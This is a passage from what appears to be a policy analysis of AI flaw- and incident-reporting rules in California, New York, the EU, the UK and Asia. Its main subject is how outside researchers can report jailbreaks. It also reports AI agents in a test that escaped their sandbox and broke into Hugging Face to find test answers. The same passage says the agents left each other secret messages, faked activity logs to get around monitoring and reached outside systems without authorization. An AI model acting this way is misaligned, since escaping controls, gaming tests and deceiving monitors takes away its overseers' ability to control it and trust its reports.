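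Both laws adopt the standard report, broad scope and the external channel in diluted form. Neither includes a safe harbor, and neither provides for coordination, because nobody is assigned to get a report to the affected developers. Unlike almost all the federal documents, both laws are binding.

### A jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose an outside researcher finds a prompt that reliably gets a covered company's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. She has tried it only from her own account, and nobody has used the information to hurt anyone.

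A jailbreak that a researcher discovers is not a critical safety incident under either law if nobody has tampered with the weights, no catastrophe has happened, and the developer still controls the model. The deception category doesn't apply because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak a user tricks the model. The developer therefore doesn't have to report the jailbreak to either state, even if the researcher sends it full details. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

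The laws also contain no invitation for her to report. On the state form, she would need to explain why the incident qualifies, and she would have no good answer. She could submit the form anyway, but officials would not have to read it. California does encourage companies to volunteer reports about models below the computing threshold, but again only for critical safety incidents.

The answer might be the same even after someone used the jailbreak. If an attacker followed the model's instructions and injured ten people, the harm would probably still be too small to count as a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 people.

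An employee on the company's risk team who found the same jailbreak could report it to California's attorney general with legal protection, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

The outsider could still use the jailbreak indirectly. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, so it might be evidence that a company had broken the law by leaving out safeguards it had promised. She could then complain publicly or to the attorney general, though only the attorney general can seek the fines. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with a new model, and OpenAI rejected the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Such a case would depend on showing that the company had broken a promise, so even a serious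 flaw might not violate the law if the company had promised little.

### The Hugging Face attack

Even the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models fell below California's reporting threshold. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off, and the models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

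Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. KQED had given two reasons in July: the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

The lack of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm does rule out three of the four categories. The exclusion for evaluations is less clear-cut. It applies only to the deception category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring. The state could still decide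 that the behavior did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the law sets no measure for this, and the developer is the first to judge it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether companies had no reportable incidents or failed to report them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack.

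### What California's experts had recommended

After vetoing a broader AI safety bill in 2024, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on June 17, 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53. Ruth Appel, who co-wrote the report, had also written with Longpre on coordinated flaw reporting, so the report's link to the researchers' proposals is fairly direct.

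The report recommended adverse-event reporting, in which a government body collects reports of harm from a technology already in use, as in aviation and healthcare. Developers would have to report AI incidents and users could choose to, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The experts also observed that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers. They recommended giving outside evaluators safe harbors similar to those for cybersecurity testers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

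| Recommendation | What SB 53 provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report incidents | They must report critical safety incidents only | Diluted |
| Users can report voluntarily | Anyone can report a critical safety incident, but officials need not review it | Diluted |
| Government runs the system | The Office of Emergency Services does | Adopted |
| Third parties assess risks | Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but need not hire any | Diluted |
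| Outside evaluators get a safe harbor | Nothing | Ignored |
| Whistleblower protection covers more than violations of law | It covers catastrophic dangers too, but only for employees who work on these risks | Diluted |

Lawmakers knew about the report. They praised the group's "sound principles" in SB 53's opening findings, and a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented the bill as a way to implement the group's recommendations. At that point the bill still included independent audits, which legislators later removed.

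As state law, a California safe harbor could not have waived claims under federal anti-hacking or copyright law. But the legislature could probably have required large developers to publish a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

A better argument for the narrow definition of an incident is that an emergency office is poorly suited to receiving a report of every jailbreak. The DEF CON reviewers had to return most of the reports they received. This argument supports sending flaw reports to someone else, but SB 53 does not make anyone else responsible for them.

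### The position in late 2026

By early December 2026, there was no sign that California had changed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

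California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to advise legislators by January 1, 2027 on three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident, so its review could lead legislators to extend the law to many more companies and still leave the researcher's jailbreak outside that category.

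New York's office has more discretion. It can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, which could in principle include near misses or flaws. It does not appear to have issued any by early December.

If an equivalent federal reporting standard emerges, either state may accept reports made under it in place of those its own law requires. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not.

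California's first annual summary was not yet due. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, that California still had to decide, among other choices, how to sort incident information. They urged the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By then, Illinois had enacted a third law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

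President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as another National Law Review article recounts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

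Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the bill's own transparency duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws. None of these bills had become law by early December, so California's reporting duty remained in force and New York's was still due to begin within weeks.

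## The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The European Union goes further than California or New York. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report an incident that has killed or seriously harmed even one person. Most of the leading developers have also signed a Code of Practice in which they promise not to retaliate against certain outside testers. But each company chooses which testers the promise covers, and the Code does not require it to accept outsiders' reports about anything except security. When the Code came out in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

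### The reporting duties in the act

The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks and keep them secure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

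Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025 the Commission asked for comments on draft guidance for this duty (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft expressly excludes the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025). Legislators have since postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models.

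Both duties depend on the act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, must directly or indirectly lead to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

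If a chatbot recommended a fatal drug dose to one patient, the result could therefore count as a serious incident in Europe, although it would not under either state's law. Flaws that have not hurt anyone do not count as serious incidents.

A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can raise an alarm earlier. Under Article 90, it can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or falls under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission can then investigate. A researcher could try to interest a panel member in her finding, but Article 90 gives her no right to submit it or get an answer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was chairing the panel by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

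### A voluntary code and its signatories

Article 55 contains little detail, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that companies could follow. It published the code on July 10, 2025. The Commission describes the code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where the official text is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

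A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the *EU AI Act*. Under Article 89, the AI Office can monitor whether signatories keep to the Code.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the provisions on incidents and outside testers. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories, including xAI, run six of the eight services on which Kuszmar's jailbreak worked. Meta and DeepSeek, which are not on the list, run the other two.

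Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the chapter covers. The chapter's chairs assumed, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

### Channels for outsiders

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. It lists eleven example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, incident reporting forms, bug bounties and support for independent research. Signatories must "take into account" these methods but need not use them. A company could consider a bug bounty, decide that user feedback and log analysis were enough, and still comply if its monitoring as a whole was appropriate.

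Measure 9.1 has the same weakness. Signatories must help users, app makers and other third parties report serious incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". A company without such a channel has nothing to tell them about. It must still look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so a researcher who publishes evidence of harm may reach the company through these sources.

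The firmest provision on reporting channels is in an appendix about cybersecurity. Under Appendix 4.5, signatories provide secure channels for third parties to report security issues. They also run bug bounties for the public-facing parts of their systems, "as appropriate" to the systemic risk. Signatories may depart from either measure if they achieve the same objective by other means.

These measures are meant to prevent model theft and unauthorized access. A company should therefore have a channel for reporting a way to copy a model's weights, but it may not have one for reporting a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, because it can treat jailbreaks as a safety problem rather than a security issue. The security commitment also does not apply to any model less capable than one that the public can download.

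### Protection for chosen testers

The Code is much stronger on access and retaliation. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version lets evaluators see what the model would do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, without having to defeat them themselves. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and are free to reach their own conclusions.

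Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Lawsuits and account suspensions would both seem to count, so the wording covers the two promises that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet five conditions:

- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly permitted it.
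- They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
- They don't deliberately use their access in ways that put public safety and security at significant risk.
- They don't use findings to threaten anyone, although publishing on an agreed schedule does not count as a threat.
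- They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, a company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, less than half of the 90 days that the 2024 safe-harbor paper treated as usual. The company can insist on a longer delay if one is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A developer could plausibly claim this about any jailbreak that helps people make weapons. If the evaluator disagrees, the Code does not specify who decides.

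The main weakness is that companies select the evaluators. They must publish criteria for assessing applications, but the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators and provides no right of appeal. On the most natural reading, a researcher who never applied or was rejected has no protection, even if she meets all five conditions. The access rule also doesn't apply when a company considers its model at least as safe as a reference model, which may be one it released before the Code.

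It is reasonable for developers to choose who gets access to a model without safeguards, but harder to justify limiting the promise not to retaliate to the people they choose. The drafters could have extended that promise to anyone who tests the public version and follows the conditions, without reducing companies' control over access.

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for systemic risks before release, unless it is similarly safe to a reference model or the company has searched for evaluators and failed to appoint any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one way to search. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them.

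Companies include these evaluators' reports in the Model Report, a risk assessment they submit to the AI Office. Confidentiality agreements may limit what companies include, but the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. Outside findings can therefore reach a regulator fairly dependably, but only if they come from evaluators the company appointed.

### Contents and deadlines of incident reports

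Once a serious incident has occurred, the Code becomes far more specific. Measure 9.2 requires the company to report, as far as it knows:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved and the material that shows its involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do, and what it recommends to the authorities
- a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed
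- related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses

The root cause analysis contains much of what Longpre and Appel wanted in a flaw report, including information that could help others reproduce the behavior. But the company writes it, and only after a serious incident. The Code specifies no fields for a report from an outsider.

Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

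| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report can omit the root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must keep the records for at least five years under Measure 9.4.

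The legal scope of the five-day category is unclear. The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it also caused one of the harms listed in the act, such as serious damage to property.

Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline. A company may have to revise its Model Report or its wider safety framework after a near miss, and it can include data on near misses in a later incident report.

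### A jailbreak under the Code

The outside researcher whose nerve-agent jailbreak neither state law covered would do somewhat better in Europe. This assumes that the developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter and that the researcher has never applied to be an evaluator.

Her options for reporting the jailbreak depend on the company, which may accept jailbreak reports through its security channel, offer another form, or provide only the thumbs-down button. If it closes her account after reading her message, Measure 3.5 probably doesn't protect her.

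The company has less freedom once it knows about the jailbreak. Help with chemical weapons falls under one of the four risks that every signatory must assess; the others are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its safeguards must also withstand attempts at jailbreaking. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the finding materially undermines its case for the model's safety, it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. If it no longer considers the risk acceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

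The duty therefore begins when the company has good reason to think the jailbreak is serious, and its own staff make that judgment first. If they conclude that a chemist could find everything in the instructions in a library, the AI Office may hear nothing about the jailbreak. A company normally has to update the report only every six months for its most capable models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues more broadly that companies still partly set the criteria for their own compliance, including when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible.

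If an attacker used the jailbreak to seriously injure ten people, the company would have 15 days to report it, or 10 days if someone died. California's law probably wouldn't cover an attack that small.

The Code does not require the company to warn other developers whose models give the same answer. The AI Office may send signatories information about risks, which they must then consider in their own assessments, but the Office has no duty to circulate the jailbreak.

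The researcher would also have trouble making a formal complaint. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public but excludes complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the rules for general-purpose models. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, it does cover AI systems that a model's developer has built. She could therefore use it if the chatbot seemed to break another part of the act, but she would have to give her name.

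Other people have better reporting routes. App makers that build on someone else's model can complain about breaches of Article 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Employees, contractors and shareholders can use a whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous, follow a report's progress and answer questions about it. This is almost exactly the interface that Longpre and Appel proposed, but only people with a professional connection to a provider may use it.

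Applied to the Code, the yardstick gives these verdicts:

| Part | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report | Diluted | Companies' incident reports have set contents, but outsiders' flaw reports do not |
| Broad scope | Diluted | Safety counts alongside security, and before any harm, but the risk must be systemic |
| External channel | Diluted | Signatories need a channel only for security issues |
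| Safe harbor | Diluted | Bars legal and technical retaliation, but only against selected evaluators |
| Coordination | Diluted | The AI Office may share information about risks but does not have to |

Scope is the hardest point to judge. The Code names discriminatory bias and a tendency to invent information as possible sources of systemic risk, so it has some relevance to the biased image generator and the made-up court cases. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, so a picture of an all-male surgical team is unlikely to qualify.

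NIST's draft guide was rated higher on safe harbor because it would protect any researcher who acts in good faith and follows the company's policy. The EU Code of Practice protects fewer people, but companies have signed it, and a regulator can ask them whether they have complied.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties took effect. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

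Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with these powers had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

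The Commission published an official form for companies to report serious incidents on November 4, 2025, and its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal would have expected a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The form is for providers, so it does not give outside researchers a standard way to describe a flaw.

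OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although California officials thought it fell below their state's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Part of the uncertainty concerns unreleased models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model.

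Signatories to the Code promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. It is unclear whether the AI Office could fine a company for breaking that promise if the AI Act itself did not apply.

The attack also suggests that companies should have a deadline for reporting near misses. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. If companies had to report such events promptly, even for models still in testing, the AI Office might have known about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

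In September, independent security researchers also published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

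Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The definition allows that reading, because an attempted attack that harms nobody is at most a near miss. The RubyGems researchers had found the kind of flaw a regulator would want to hear about early, but the act did not clearly require anyone to report it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the AI Office took its first known enforcement step in October, when it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under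 human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the act applied to these incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The answers could show how many outside evaluators the two companies have accepted and on what terms, if the AI Office asked for that and publishes it. By early December there was no public sign that the office had fined either company.

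## National AI plans and official guidance in other countries

In October 2023, the British government described a reporting channel almost as broad as the one Longpre's group proposed in 2025, but made it optional for companies. The government's 2025 code of practice uses firmer language, which a European standard has since copied, but both the code and the standard cover only security. None of these documents legally requires developers to accept reports from outsiders.

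### The 2023 paper

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) five days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit. The document describes nine kinds of safety practice for companies developing the most capable models. One is a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities" for outsiders to tell a company about problems in a model it has already released.

The paper uses "vulnerability" much more loosely than the managers of the CVE list do. It includes safety issues as well as security issues, and suggests that a company could accept reports of any of these:

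- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model follows hostile instructions hidden in material it reads
- attacks that extract private information, such as personal details from the training data
- harmful uses of a model that the developer has not yet addressed
- behavior that departs substantially from what users want
- poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to make the model worse
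- bias and discrimination
- poor performance, such as a healthcare chatbot giving patients wrong information

The biased image generator would qualify, and the invented court cases would probably count as poor performance. NIST's later draft guide covers neither.

According to the paper, companies should publish a clear, user-friendly process for receiving reports and make sure it works. The paper does not specify which fields a report should contain or suggest that reporters should be able to track their reports.

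The paper concludes that public reporting may not be justified when a developer doesn't know how to fix a flaw in a model. In ordinary software, the prospect of publication pushes a company to write a patch, but publishing an unfixable flaw in a model could mostly help attackers. This concern is reasonable, but the exception would also give developers an excuse to keep any hard-to-fix jailbreak secret indefinitely. The 2024 safe-harbor paper avoided this problem by setting a time limit.

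Companies would also set up ways to report a vulnerability to the authorities, the police and other affected organizations, which could include rival developers whose models have the same flaw. However, each company would write its own rules on whom to tell.

A separate passage on cybersecurity suggests that security researchers who report vulnerabilities should "receive legal safe harbour for doing so". It does not propose any protection against account suspensions, and it is unclear whether someone testing for bias would count as a security researcher.

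The UK government called the paper a "potential menu" of practices and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. It had collected ideas from companies, academics and civil society. The paper appeared months before the two 2024 papers behind the Longpre group's plan, so those papers cannot account for its breadth.

*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* found that companies had made little progress by February 2024, based on an examination of their channels and test reports submitted to them. A company could have reached the top five just by listing a contact email and answering queries. Companies scored much better on cybersecurity than on vulnerabilities in their models.

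### The 2025 code of practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) applies to developers, meaning anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and to "system operators", the businesses that build AI into their own operations. Both "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". In the code, "shall" marks a requirement, but following the code is voluntary.

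The code sets no format for reports, includes no safe harbor, and does not list what a disclosure policy must cover. Its general scope is cybersecurity, so the biased image generator is clearly outside it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The code's glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. This definition describes a jailbreak quite well, and DeepSeek would have had trouble using it to dismiss Kuszmar's finding. But Larkfield, the fictional developer that sends people with jailbreaks to a thumbs-down button, could probably still claim to follow the code because it has published a clear policy.

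Under one provision, developers who cannot resolve a security threat must tell the system operators, who must then tell their users. A bank that runs a chatbot on someone else's model might therefore hear about an unfixed weakness, but other developers whose models have the same weakness would not.

The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by the technology company Kainos, recommends that a disclosure policy explain how to report a vulnerability and how long the company will take to acknowledge and resolve it. The guide refers companies that run large language model platforms to ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. For a small organization that releases an open model, it suggests a contact email and a commitment to respond within 48 hours.

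The guide offers more to employees. It suggests a template for staff to report problems with a chatbot, including inappropriate responses. In another example, employees who notice bias in a fraud-detection system can report it anonymously and later learn what the company did about it. A company could offer the same template to the public.

### Why the code covers only security

UK officials considered a wider scope and rejected it. They consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses, according to the government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Half of the 100 people and organizations that answered a question about gaps wanted additional principles or provisions. Much of their feedback concerned ethics, bias and safety, but officials did not act on it because other teams in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were responsible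 for those subjects. Officials also replaced "safety" with "security" in one provision to make the scope clearer.

They also decided against adding detailed sub-provisions, partly because they did not want the code to be prescriptive. This helps explain why the requirement for a disclosure policy is only one sentence long.

The division of labor makes some sense, because a cybersecurity team is poorly placed to decide whether a picture is discriminatory. But the other work that the UK government cited doesn't give someone who finds a biased model a way to report it to the developer. On bias, the government mentioned a competition that had awarded more than £465,000 for technical and social solutions. On safety, it mentioned the Online Safety Act, which regulates illegal content and content harmful to children on certain online services.

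### The European standard

The British government always intended to turn its code into an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard on December 8. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK traces the standard to the British code and to earlier security guidelines from British and American agencies.

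The sentence on disclosure policies in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is identical to the British one. Months of further work therefore added no report format, wider scope or legal protection for outsiders.

The standard could still make disclosure policies more common. ETSI set September 30, 2026, as the deadline for national standards bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a hospital buying an AI system could make it a condition of purchase. A companion ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The hospital could then check that its supplier had published a policy, though this would not show how well the supplier's staff handled reports.

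### Official advice on jailbreaks

British agencies came closer to the 2025 proposal in a blog post that September, *From bugs to bypasses*. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, wrote it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The post considers how software disclosure practices could apply to "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks.

The agencies thought the new bounty programs from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, and to look for and address weaknesses themselves before inviting the public. They also said reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs. Both qualities were central to the form and interface that Longpre and Appel described.

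The agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, as the DEF CON reviewers had found. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies wanted developers to have mature security and disclosure processes first, because staff might otherwise mishandle reports. The advice drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

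They left some of the hardest problems to further research, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a model is in use, and whether organizations could work together on attacks that, like Kuszmar's, transfer between models.

### The national plan and the promised law

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from January 2025, is mainly about economic growth. Its safety recommendations are to expand AISI's research, give regulators more AI expertise and fund tools that check whether AI systems work as claimed. They include no channel for outsiders to report flaws. The US AI Action Plan went further by calling for agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they knew about. In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions in its plan. None of the remaining actions would create a new reporting channel for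 researchers.

A binding duty would have needed legislation. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, repeated a promise to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of the year.

HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), from February, still urged the government to support formal disclosure mechanisms and "robust protections for good-faith researchers". HackerOne sells bug bounty services, so it has a commercial interest in the first request. The second matches what independent researchers have wanted since 2024.

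The verdicts below cover the three British documents and the European standard.

| Document | Standard report | Broad scope | External channel | Safe harbor | Coordination | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper on emerging processes, 2023 | Ignored | Adopted | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | No |
| UK code of practice, 2025 | Ignored | Diluted | Diluted | Ignored | Diluted | No |
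| ETSI standard, 2025 | Ignored | Diluted | Diluted | Ignored | Diluted | No |
| UK action plan, 2025 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | No |

The British texts covered fewer kinds of flaws as their wording became firmer. The 2023 paper could include almost every kind because its suggestions were optional. The later code set requirements that organizations of any size might have to show they had met. For security flaws, an international standard and the NCSC's disclosure toolkit already existed, but there was no equally established procedure for reports of bias or made-up facts. That gap probably did as much to narrow the code as any objection to the researchers' ideas.

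### Rules in Asia

China is a partial exception to this pattern because its binding rules cover more than security. Its 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products require manufacturers to keep a reporting channel open and to tell the industry ministry within two days of learning about a vulnerability. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require companies offering these services to the public to run a complaints channel, publish their response times and tell people the outcome. A user could presumably complain about a biased image, but the complaints channel is not designed for technical evidence, and the measures do not give testers a safe harbor.

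Singapore's 2024 governance framework for generative AI is closer to the researchers' idea. It suggests that developers adopt the software industry's practice of vulnerability reporting and also open channels for reporting safety problems, but it is only guidance. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a national database of AI incidents, which would be most useful after a flaw had caused harm.

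South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to monitor and respond to safety incidents. This duty covers a company's own risk management, so it does not by itself give outsiders a way to report flaws. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that has no penalties for companies and leaves most details to voluntary guidelines.

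## Drafting records and lobbying: what was cut and why

The EU Code of Practice went through three published drafts before the final text, and the second and third explain most of the changes. Those explanations suggest that protection for outside testers narrowed mainly because companies objected to giving testers open access to models. No draft seems to have required a general channel for flaw reports, so none was cut.

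### How the promise to testers changed

The first draft, from November 14, 2024, said only that companies should enable independent testing after release, which "could" include giving researchers access and assuring them that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research. The second draft, published on December 19 according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), was much firmer. Developers of closed models would create a "safe harbour regime" for external assessors and give them "non-restrictive access" to released models if they followed rules of engagement.

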